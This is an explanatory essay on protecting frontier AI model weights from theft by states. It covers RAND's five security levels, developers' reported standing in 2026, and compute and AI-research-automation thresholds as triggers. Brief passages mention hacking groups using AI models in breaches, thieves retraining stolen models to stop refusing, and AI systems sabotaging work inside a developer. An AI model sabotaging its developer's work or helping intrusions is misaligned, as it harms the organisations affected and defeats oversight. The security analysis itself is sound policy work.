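# When is an AI model valuable enough to need protection from states? Measures of general capability as triggers for model-weight security

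## Model weights, security levels and what a trigger is for

Model-weight security is the protection of trained artificial intelligence (AI) models against theft. Large models like those behind ChatGPT or Claude cost a great deal to train but almost nothing to copy, and the best state hackers can get into most systems that private companies run. Developers and governments broadly accept that some models will be valuable enough to need protection even from those hackers, but deciding which ones is much harder. Testers can check whether a model helps someone design a biological weapon, but they have no comparable check for whether a stolen copy would give a rival state a broad economic and military advantage. The people who write security policies have therefore proposed stand-ins: the amount of computation used in training, how much AI research the model can do by itself, how long a task it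 can finish, or its score on an index built from many tests. Each could serve as a trigger, which is a stated condition for requiring a stated level of protection.

### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts the next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions are good. The trained model relies on the weights for everything it does, from translating a contract to finding a flaw in a web server. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time) take up terabytes and would fit on a few ordinary disks.

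Making that file costs far more than using it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose scale for weight security is now widely accepted, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three quarters of a word. At that price, $78 million would buy a thief more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or nearly 12 trillion words. Both models are old now, but this gap is why the weights are worth stealing. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, points out in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that training costs leave out talent and infrastructure, so the full gap is wider. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. But RAND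 considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might work it out from the file itself.

Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's supervision. When people use a model through its developer's website or programming interface, the developer can see their requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Just Security gives the example of GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Anthropic's model in its operations. Anthropic discovered the group and cut it off only because the model was running on a service that Anthropic could monitor. A developer can't cut off access to a stolen copy, and the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

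The original owner also cannot get the stolen copy back. The owner may not even notice the theft, because copying leaves the original file in place, and the thief can make more copies before anyone starts looking. Models have already leaked permanently without a state's resources. RAND cites a language model from Meta in 2023 and another from the French company Mistral in early 2024, and ranks at least one of them among the best models at the time.

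A stolen copy gives the thief only one version of the model. It comes without the training data or most of the know-how for building the next model, although *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The thief's advantage shrinks as other developers catch up, and it disappears once somebody publishes an equally good model for anyone to download.

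### RAND's five security levels

To build its scale of security levels (SLs), RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, and asked the specialists how feasible each one was for attackers of five sizes. Each level is the protection a system needs against attackers of one of those sizes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who work at RAND, reprint the attacker definitions in full. The table pairs these definitions with the levels and a few of the controls on RAND's lists. Each level also includes all the controls of the levels below it.

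| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, mandatory outside reviews |
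| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with few resources and a lot of access | Software interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
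| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, often the same states, but they differ in how badly the state wants the weights. An SL4 attacker is a competent intelligence service doing its ordinary work, and the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred operations of that size in a year. An SL5 attacker is the same kind of service pursuing one of the handful of targets its government cares about most, with ten times the people, a hundred times the money and techniques years ahead of anything public. RAND writes that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be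 claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones. The phrase "state-grade security" covers both levels, so a policy that uses it without specifying one leaves the attacker's budget uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

So a developer who chooses between SL4 and SL5 is guessing at another government's priorities. A model that can do a lot of valuable work is more likely to be one of those priorities, which is the reason general capability matters for weight security.

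Three controls show what changes above SL3. The first limits how fast data can leave. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. At SL4, hardware also limits how fast data can leave the storage system, which makes copying the weights out slow because they are so large. A one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to transfer at one megabyte per second, and nearly four months at a tenth of that speed. At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. RAND's specialists disagreed strongly about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

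Confidential computing is another SL4 control. It uses special hardware to protect data while a processor is using it, so that somebody who has taken over the surrounding machine still can't read the weights. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly favoured it, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production. The third control is redundancy, which rises from two independent layers at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND reasons that a state will have many "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the maker, so a defender should expect several layers to fail.

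The benchmarks are estimates, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its researchers have since designed a data centre for running models at SL5.

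### Where the leading developers stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, in an account of that story published by The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter and said it could not verify the claim. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

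Anthropic disputed the story's description of the assessments and replied that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a fair objection to the exact rating, because outsiders cannot see much of what makes up SL3, such as how many employees can reach the weights, whether the interfaces resist copying, and how closely anyone watches the logs.

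The objection has much less bearing on the larger question. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in its August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. It put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with chains of new zero-days, "out of scope" for its existing protections, and said that every other frontier developer also fell short. The dispute is therefore about which side of SL3 the two companies fall on, and nobody in it places either of them at SL4.

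In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). This is weak evidence about the security of model weights. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), and entering a company's systems is usually only one step towards its best-guarded files. Still, three people are far fewer than the ten professionals in RAND's definition of an SL3 attacker. RAND sized its attackers by headcount and budget in 2024, and AI tools that do some of the hacking may now let a small team do what used to take a larger one.

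### Why protection waits for a trigger

No developer holds every model at SL5 from the start, mainly because the controls disrupt daily work. RAND found that cost and effort rise steeply with each level, and that SL4 requires significantly larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Some of its specialists wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so an engineer facing a critical failure on the isolated network is not allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose it. The SL5 design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has limited connectivity and fixed software, which would be awkward for a company that changes its product constantly.

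Rosen says the companies should isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such measures could also slow the development of new models. If only one company adopted them, any delay would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors.

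The shortage of qualified staff is another limit. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team that has dealt with intelligence agencies and can find zero-days itself, and few people have done this work outside government. A company that spreads these specialists across all its models will protect the important ones less well.

These arguments are good reasons not to put everything at SL4 or SL5, but poor reasons for falling short of SL3, because a company can adopt most of SL3's controls without becoming a different kind of organisation. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs could do a lot more and that someone should require them to.

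RAND's scale describes what a developer would need to stop an attacker of a given size, but RAND left open which models need which level. Developers have tried to fill that gap with frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link what a model can do to the safety and security measures it must have. This link is the trigger, and it applies to a single model, whereas the ratings in the *Financial Times* story apply to whole companies. One company could sensibly keep a weak model at SL2 and a strong one at SL4.

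### Why broad advantage needs a proxy

Some triggers are fairly easy to write because they concern a single dangerous skill. For example, to test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, testers can give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, set both groups the same planning tasks, and have experts mark the results. The test is imperfect, but it measures something close to the harm.

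Broad advantage has no such test. A state that stole a near-general model, one able to do most cognitive work at or near expert level across many fields, might use it to design chips, write military software, run intelligence analysis and speed up its own AI research, all at the same time. The gain would be the sum of many uses, most of them harmless on their own, and nobody could list them in advance. It would also depend on the thief. A state gains little if it already has a model nearly as good or lacks the computers to run millions of copies, but a state that has the computers and lacks only the model gains enormously. The gain would show up over years, long after the developer had to decide how to guard the weights.

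A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something important but hard to measure, as exam marks do for students' understanding. A proxy can diverge from what it stands for, and it diverges faster once something important depends on it. The main candidate proxies for a model's value are training compute, automation of AI research, the length of tasks a model can complete, and composite capability indices. Critics object that a model's abilities are too uneven for any of these to work.

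### Five tests of a trigger

Five tests help in comparing the candidates.

A trigger should *track value*. A model that scores higher on the measure should be worth more to a rival, and models on the same side of the threshold should be worth roughly similar amounts. This is the test a convenient proxy most easily fails, because whatever is simplest to count (chips, hours, exam questions) tends to be only an indirect measure of economic or military usefulness.

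People other than a trigger's author must be able to *measure* it. Two competent assessors given the same model and instructions should get results close enough to put the model on the same side of the line. The dispute over whether two companies are at SL3 or just under it shows how much an assessment depends on what the assessor can see.

A trigger has to *give warning* before a model becomes valuable, because RAND expects that some SL5 measures may take years to put in place. Even testing a model as soon as it is finished is too late. RAND lists training among the settings that need protection, since a thief can steal the weights from disk well before anyone runs the final evaluation.

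The measure should *resist gaming*. The developer usually runs the measurement and also pays for the security, so it has a reason to get a result just below the threshold. It can do this without lying, by choosing the easier version of a test, trying less hard to draw out the model's abilities, or redefining what counts as one model. A measure that depends on the developer's own judgement is easier to game than one an outsider can check against invoices or logs.

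A trigger should also name a definite requirement. If a company commits to "SL4 before the training run begins", an auditor could later establish whether it complied, whereas "enhanced security for highly capable models" commits nobody to anything. RAND makes a related complaint that flexible security frameworks in general lack a common yardstick, so organisations end up with very different ideas of what it takes to stop the same attacker.

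The tests conflict. Training compute is known before training starts, so it gives warning, but it may track value poorly. Observing what a model does in the economy would track its value very well but give no warning.

Any trigger will sometimes be wrong, either requiring protection that a model doesn't need (a false alarm) or failing to require protection that it does need (a missed alarm). Suppose a developer's policy requires SL4 for every model that scores above 80 on some index. One model scores 84, mostly because its developer trained it on similar questions, and a free public model does the same useful work. The developer spends a year under SL4 restrictions to protect a model no government would bother to steal. Another model scores 77 but is exceptionally good at chip design. It stays at SL3, and a foreign intelligence service steals it.

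Lowering the line to 75 would have caught the chip designer, but it would also have caused more false alarms among ordinary models. Where to put the line depends on how much harm each mistake does. Missing a model that needs protection is the worse mistake, because the developer can lift needless restrictions next year but cannot recall a stolen copy. Suppose a theft that SL4 would stop and SL3 would not did a hundred times as much harm as a year of SL4 restrictions, a ratio invented for this example. The restrictions would then be worth having whenever the chance of such a theft that year was above one in a hundred. If the ratio were five, they would be worth having only when the chance was above one in five.

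## Training compute as the trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used it more than any other measure to identify powerful models. Its main weakness is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

### Counting the operations

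For a standard language model, training compute (C) is about six times the number of parameters (N, another name for the weights) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data (D):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with a trillion weights (10^12) and 17 trillion training tokens (1.7 × 10^13) therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP.

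A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would take a year to reach 10^26 operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An auditor can compare the results of the two methods, since the total calculated from the model's size and data should be about the same as the total calculated from the number of chips and the days they ran.

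### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue mainly from scaling laws, which are regularities found in past training runs. As compute rises, a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls fairly predictably, and models with lower loss tend to do better at most tasks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Compute also isn't tied to any one skill, so it ought to rise with the broad usefulness that a rival state would want.

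The strongest advantage of training compute as a trigger is that developers can act on it before there is a model to steal, whereas test results come only afterwards. A company planning a run that costs tens of millions of dollars calculates the compute in advance. Heim and Koessler point out that it can therefore have strong cybersecurity in place from the first day of its largest runs.

Compute is also hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a benchmark while keeping its abilities, but a developer who cuts training compute without improving its methods gets a worse model. Large training runs are hard to hide, too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists detectability and the small number of chip suppliers among the reasons governments can regulate compute. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer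 used without seeing the model's design or its data. That check is weaker for a company like Google, which owns its data centres.

People without access to any records estimate training compute much less accurately. The research group Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute partly from benchmark scores, and when it tested the method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of those models, Qwen-2.5 72B, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the European Union's threshold. A compute trigger is therefore easy to check only if the law gives someone a right to see the records.

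Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. For weight security, the last variable is the model's value to a thief, which depends on what the thief already has as well as on the model's capability.

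### What the legal thresholds switch on

| Rule | Compute line | Further condition | What it requires for weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | A published framework that covers how the company secures unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
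| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The same revenue test, after amendment | A similar published framework | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | A report to the government on the physical and cyber security of weights | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | Closed weights only | An export licence, or security conditions where an exception applied | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

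A developer whose model crosses the EU's threshold must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and New York requires it within 72 hours.

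None of the three surviving laws names a security level. "Adequate" could mean SL3 or SL5, and California's duty, on its face, would let a company publish an honest account of SL2 protection and then keep to it. These laws give regulators notice of powerful models, but an auditor could not use them to fail a company for stopping at SL3.

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to using compute as a trigger for protection against states. The US Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, mainly to control exports of AI chips, but it would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could have stored such weights in most of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best published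 model, which a foreign government could download. The department announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, so it was never tested in practice.

The department took a different approach in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the department told Anthropic that two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, needed a licence for export to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. Naming models avoids the problem of measurement, but the developer learns of the requirement only when the model is finished and in use, which is far too late to start building SL4.

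The same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed a coverage test for federal law. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial criteria almost entirely determine which developers are covered. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million in 2024, and a company with a billion-dollar research budget could hardly avoid spending that much. The test therefore picks out large companies, which makes sense for duties such as publishing risk reports, but it doesn't identify which of their models need more than SL3. For security, Anthropic proposes protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise" without specifying a level. It also proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year. It expects that dangerous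 models may take less compute in future, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

### Does more compute mean a more valuable model?

The best-known critic of these thresholds is Sara Hooker, who headed the research arm of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that no government has justified the number it chose. Much of her evidence comes from small models that overtook large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

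Training compute, however, depends on the amount of data as well as the model's size. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so by the formula they used about 7 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fivefold gap. Llama-3 8B still outperformed Falcon 180B, as Hooker says, but it also came out seven months later and had better data and methods. The comparison is better evidence that methods improve than that compute doesn't matter.

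Two models released in February 2025 make a harder case for defenders of compute thresholds. xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet competed closely, yet Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3 and 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude, about a thirteenth as much. The Claude figure is imprecise, but even the top of Epoch's range is only 10^26. California's threshold would have fallen between two models that a foreign intelligence service had about equal reason to steal.

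Hooker also points out that different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, and that models for code and biology typically need less. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At least one model exceeded it sixfold without looking clearly more dangerous than earlier ones, and a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. A state might badly want a specialised model for designing chips or weapons, and such a model could fall far below any general threshold.

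Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes how the laws use their thresholds, which is mostly to require notice and testing. This is a fair defense of the laws, but it does not support using compute alone to decide when a model needs SL4.

### The same ability gets cheaper

Even a well-chosen line goes out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, because of better algorithms. Two years contain three such halvings, so an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP to produce would take

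10^26 × (1/2)^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

two years later. After about 27 months it would take less than 10^25 and fall below the EU's line as well.

For example, if the trend has held, a developer could have matched Grok-3 with less than 10^26 FLOP by about August 2026, and the resulting model would not have met California's definition of a frontier model.

The eight-month figure is an average over the eleven years ending in 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability now halves every six months, the two-year result is 6.25 × 10^24; at twelve months, it is 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the original requirement.

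### Compute that the count leaves out

The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only this stage, because later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They wrote in 2024, before reinforcement learning became central to training the best reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. A trillion-parameter model that writes ten trillion tokens of attempted answers uses about 2 × 10^25 FLOP on the writing alone, at two operations per weight per token, which is twice the EU's threshold. Lawmakers can close this gap by defining training compute more broadly, and some have. California counts reinforcement learning and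 other later training, and the EU Act's introductory text also counts the generation of synthetic training data.

Compute used at run time is harder to include in a threshold. A finished model often does better if it writes out a long chain of reasoning, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold covering this would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. For weight security, the relevant user is whoever steals the model, and a state with large data centres could use far more compute on each question than the developer offers its customers.

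It is unclear how much run-time compute can improve a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that gains level off unless researchers do a lot of work, so a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. But it also reproduces a result in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that techniques applied after training would rarely let a model catch up with one trained on orders of magnitude more compute, but that now looks less certain.

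A third gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers. The law firm Fenwick explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the smaller model could be nearly as capable and still take less than 10^25 FLOP to train, although the EU can also classify models by benchmarks and other indicators. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all probably below 10^25 FLOP. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million.

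The large model stays above the compute threshold and is as worth stealing as before. But its developer might protect it at SL4 and a smaller model distilled from it at only SL2, leaving much of the same ability less protected. Counting the large model's training compute towards the smaller one would prevent this, at least when one company makes both. Outsiders who distil a model through its public interface don't have access to its weights, so no weight-security trigger applies to them.

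### How many models are over the lines

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so today's totals are higher.

Forecasts give a rough idea of how much higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario, 80 in the high) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were about to pass the EU's threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged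 the European Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

The frontier has moved far past both lines, so the thirty models above a line are not the thirty most worth stealing. If they were, the number would be manageable. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used in notable training runs grew about fourfold a year. If the largest runs have kept growing at that rate since Grok-3, they now use about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, some 60 times California's line and 600 times the EU's. This estimate is an extrapolation because companies rarely publish how much compute they use.

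The EU's threshold now covers models that states have no reason to steal. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the threshold, and anyone has been able to download it since 2024. California's threshold still excludes most models, but it treats a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP the same as one trained with perhaps sixty times as much. If crossing either threshold required SL4 today, developers would assign scarce security staff to protect models that no government would bother to steal.

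### Moving the line

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that governments can change the number. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold as technology develops, and California's law requires yearly recommendations on whether to update its definitions. Whether to raise or lower a threshold is less obvious. Heim and Koessler explain that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because less compute now produces the same ability, but also a reason to raise it, because more small companies and academic groups can now reach it.

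The case for raising the compute threshold is stronger for weight theft than for biological weapons. A model that helps someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous when ten other models can do the same. But a stolen model gives a state an advantage only if the state couldn't have got something similar another way. If better algorithms have spread, the state can train last year's frontier model itself for a fraction of the original cost. If the developer has kept them secret, the stolen weights remain valuable for longer.

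This is also an argument for setting the threshold relative to the frontier. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold one order of magnitude below the model with the most training compute, which on the extrapolation above would now be about 6 × 10^26. Hooker would set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year and combine compute with other measures. A percentile works badly for security, because nobody knows the year's distribution until the year is over, and some models will always be in the top few per cent whether or not they are worth stealing. A regulator would need each company's confidential figures to calculate a threshold tied to the largest run.

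Neither version compares the model with what the thief already has. The Diffusion Rule did so, at least in part, by exempting closed models weaker than the best published one, and a future rule could reuse that exemption.

Effective compute corrects directly for better algorithms. It multiplies the operations performed by the gain in efficiency since some reference date, so 10^26 FLOP used with methods eight times as efficient counts as 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers can use it internally to decide when to test a model. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now, because researchers have not agreed which measure of performance to use. An outsider would also need to know the company's methods to check the result.

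### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's main reply is that compute should only start the process. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine the protection it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise holds that compute should not be a direct input to high-stakes decisions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts many of the criticisms but defends compute as an easy, imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

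Developers know a model's training compute before they have its test results, and waiting for those results before securing the weights would waste that advantage. Heim and Koessler make an exception for precautionary measures, which they would allow based on compute alone as long as the developer can drop them once tests show that the model doesn't need them. Applied to weights, a developer planning one of the world's largest training runs would put the stronger protection in place before the run starts, test the model during training, and relax the protection if the model turns out to be no better than what anyone can download. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, say that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling" in their scheme for controlling access to models. The same rule would suit weights, since a model with modest compute and exceptional test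 results would still get stronger protection.

The plan for a single training run gives a few months' notice, which is too little for SL5 measures that take years. A company's building plans give more notice, because it orders chips and electricity long before using them for training. The number and speed of the chips set an upper limit on the compute of its future models. If its training compute grows fourfold a year, a company that trains with 6 × 10^27 FLOP now will be training with about 10^29 in two years. It could design the data centre for that run to meet SL5 from the start, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

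## Automation of AI research as the trigger

Besides compute, which is an input to a model, several developers track whether the model can automate AI research. This means doing, or greatly speeding up, the research and engineering that produces better AI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared twelve developers' policies and found that six track this ability: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the coding company Magic. Meta, xAI and Nvidia were among the companies that did not list it.

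### Why one ability might stand for the rest

A stolen model ordinarily goes out of date as the developer's staff build better ones. But if the model can do the staff's work, the thief can run many copies of it to find better training methods. Those methods produce a successor that is better at research and at most other things, and the thief can use the successor to repeat the process. After a few rounds, the thief may have a model that can design weapons, even if the stolen one could not.

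Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe much the same danger in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. Attackers could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems "without needing to build up a talented workforce of human researchers". A leaked system of this kind could also keep improving.

This would make AI research the best single sign of broad advantage, because testers would only have to measure the one ability that leads to the others. Google writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that a model able to fully automate AI research could quickly take its user to capabilities "much more powerful" than those in the framework's other thresholds, which cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024, partly because automating AI research may be an early sign that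 models can soon automate research in other fields, according to the changelog in its own frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

### What the argument assumes

The thief must have enough chips, and Google limits its claim to actors "with adequate computational resources". A model with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to write one token. By Heim and Koessler's figure for the A100 chip, 10,000 of them running at their rated speed could generate about 1.6 million tokens a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, they could run some 3,000 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second. The same chips would need about 60 years at full speed to perform 6 × 10^27 operations, the rough estimate for one of today's largest training runs. A thief with 10,000 of these older chips could therefore run thousands of copies of the model as researchers but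 could not train the frontier model they designed.

Better methods could make up for some of the missing chips. To match that training run in a year, the thief would need methods about 60 times as efficient. If efficiency triples every year, that takes nearly four years of research.

The argument also assumes that improvements continue. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. AI agents might improve their own algorithms and so become better at improving algorithms, or a model might write training data, learn from it, and then write better data. They call both speculative and are highly uncertain whether either would lead to rapid improvement. If each round of research gives a smaller gain than the last, the thief gets a somewhat better model and then makes little further progress.

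Another assumption is that the research ability is in the weights. Google doubts this for models that speed up research without fully automating it. It expects the speedup to come from combining models with the company's workflows, which would make the weights alone less valuable to a thief. This is reasonable, but an intruder who can reach the weights may also be able to reach the code around them, and Clymer and colleagues want developers to protect all their critical AI software. Google's objection also matters less as automation becomes more complete, since a model that can do a whole team's work can presumably rebuild the team's tools.

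Stealing a model doesn't take it away from its owner, who can still use it for research and may have more chips, so the thief might never overtake the owner. But a state that cuts its lag from two years to six months has still gained a great deal, particularly over countries that have no such model.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold several times, which shows how hard it is to define. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. AI R&D-4 was the ability to do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. AI R&D-5 was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning that the effective compute of the world's best model would grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

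Anthropic estimated the average year from three factors. Training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training were worth about 3-fold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two such years give about a 1,200-fold increase, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. Without it, an average year comes to about 12-fold and the threshold to about 140-fold, so the threshold is much less precise than it appears.

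Theft was the main concern only at the higher level. In May 2025 Anthropic explained that the dangers at AI R&D-4, the lower level, generally came from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company and did not depend on anyone stealing the weights. This explanation may understate what a thief would gain, because a state with enough chips could run thousands of copies of a competent junior researcher.

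On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced both levels with a single threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. As a working test, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed this threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

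Readers pointed out that this could mean AI doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of the people improving them. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it meant the rate at which models improve.

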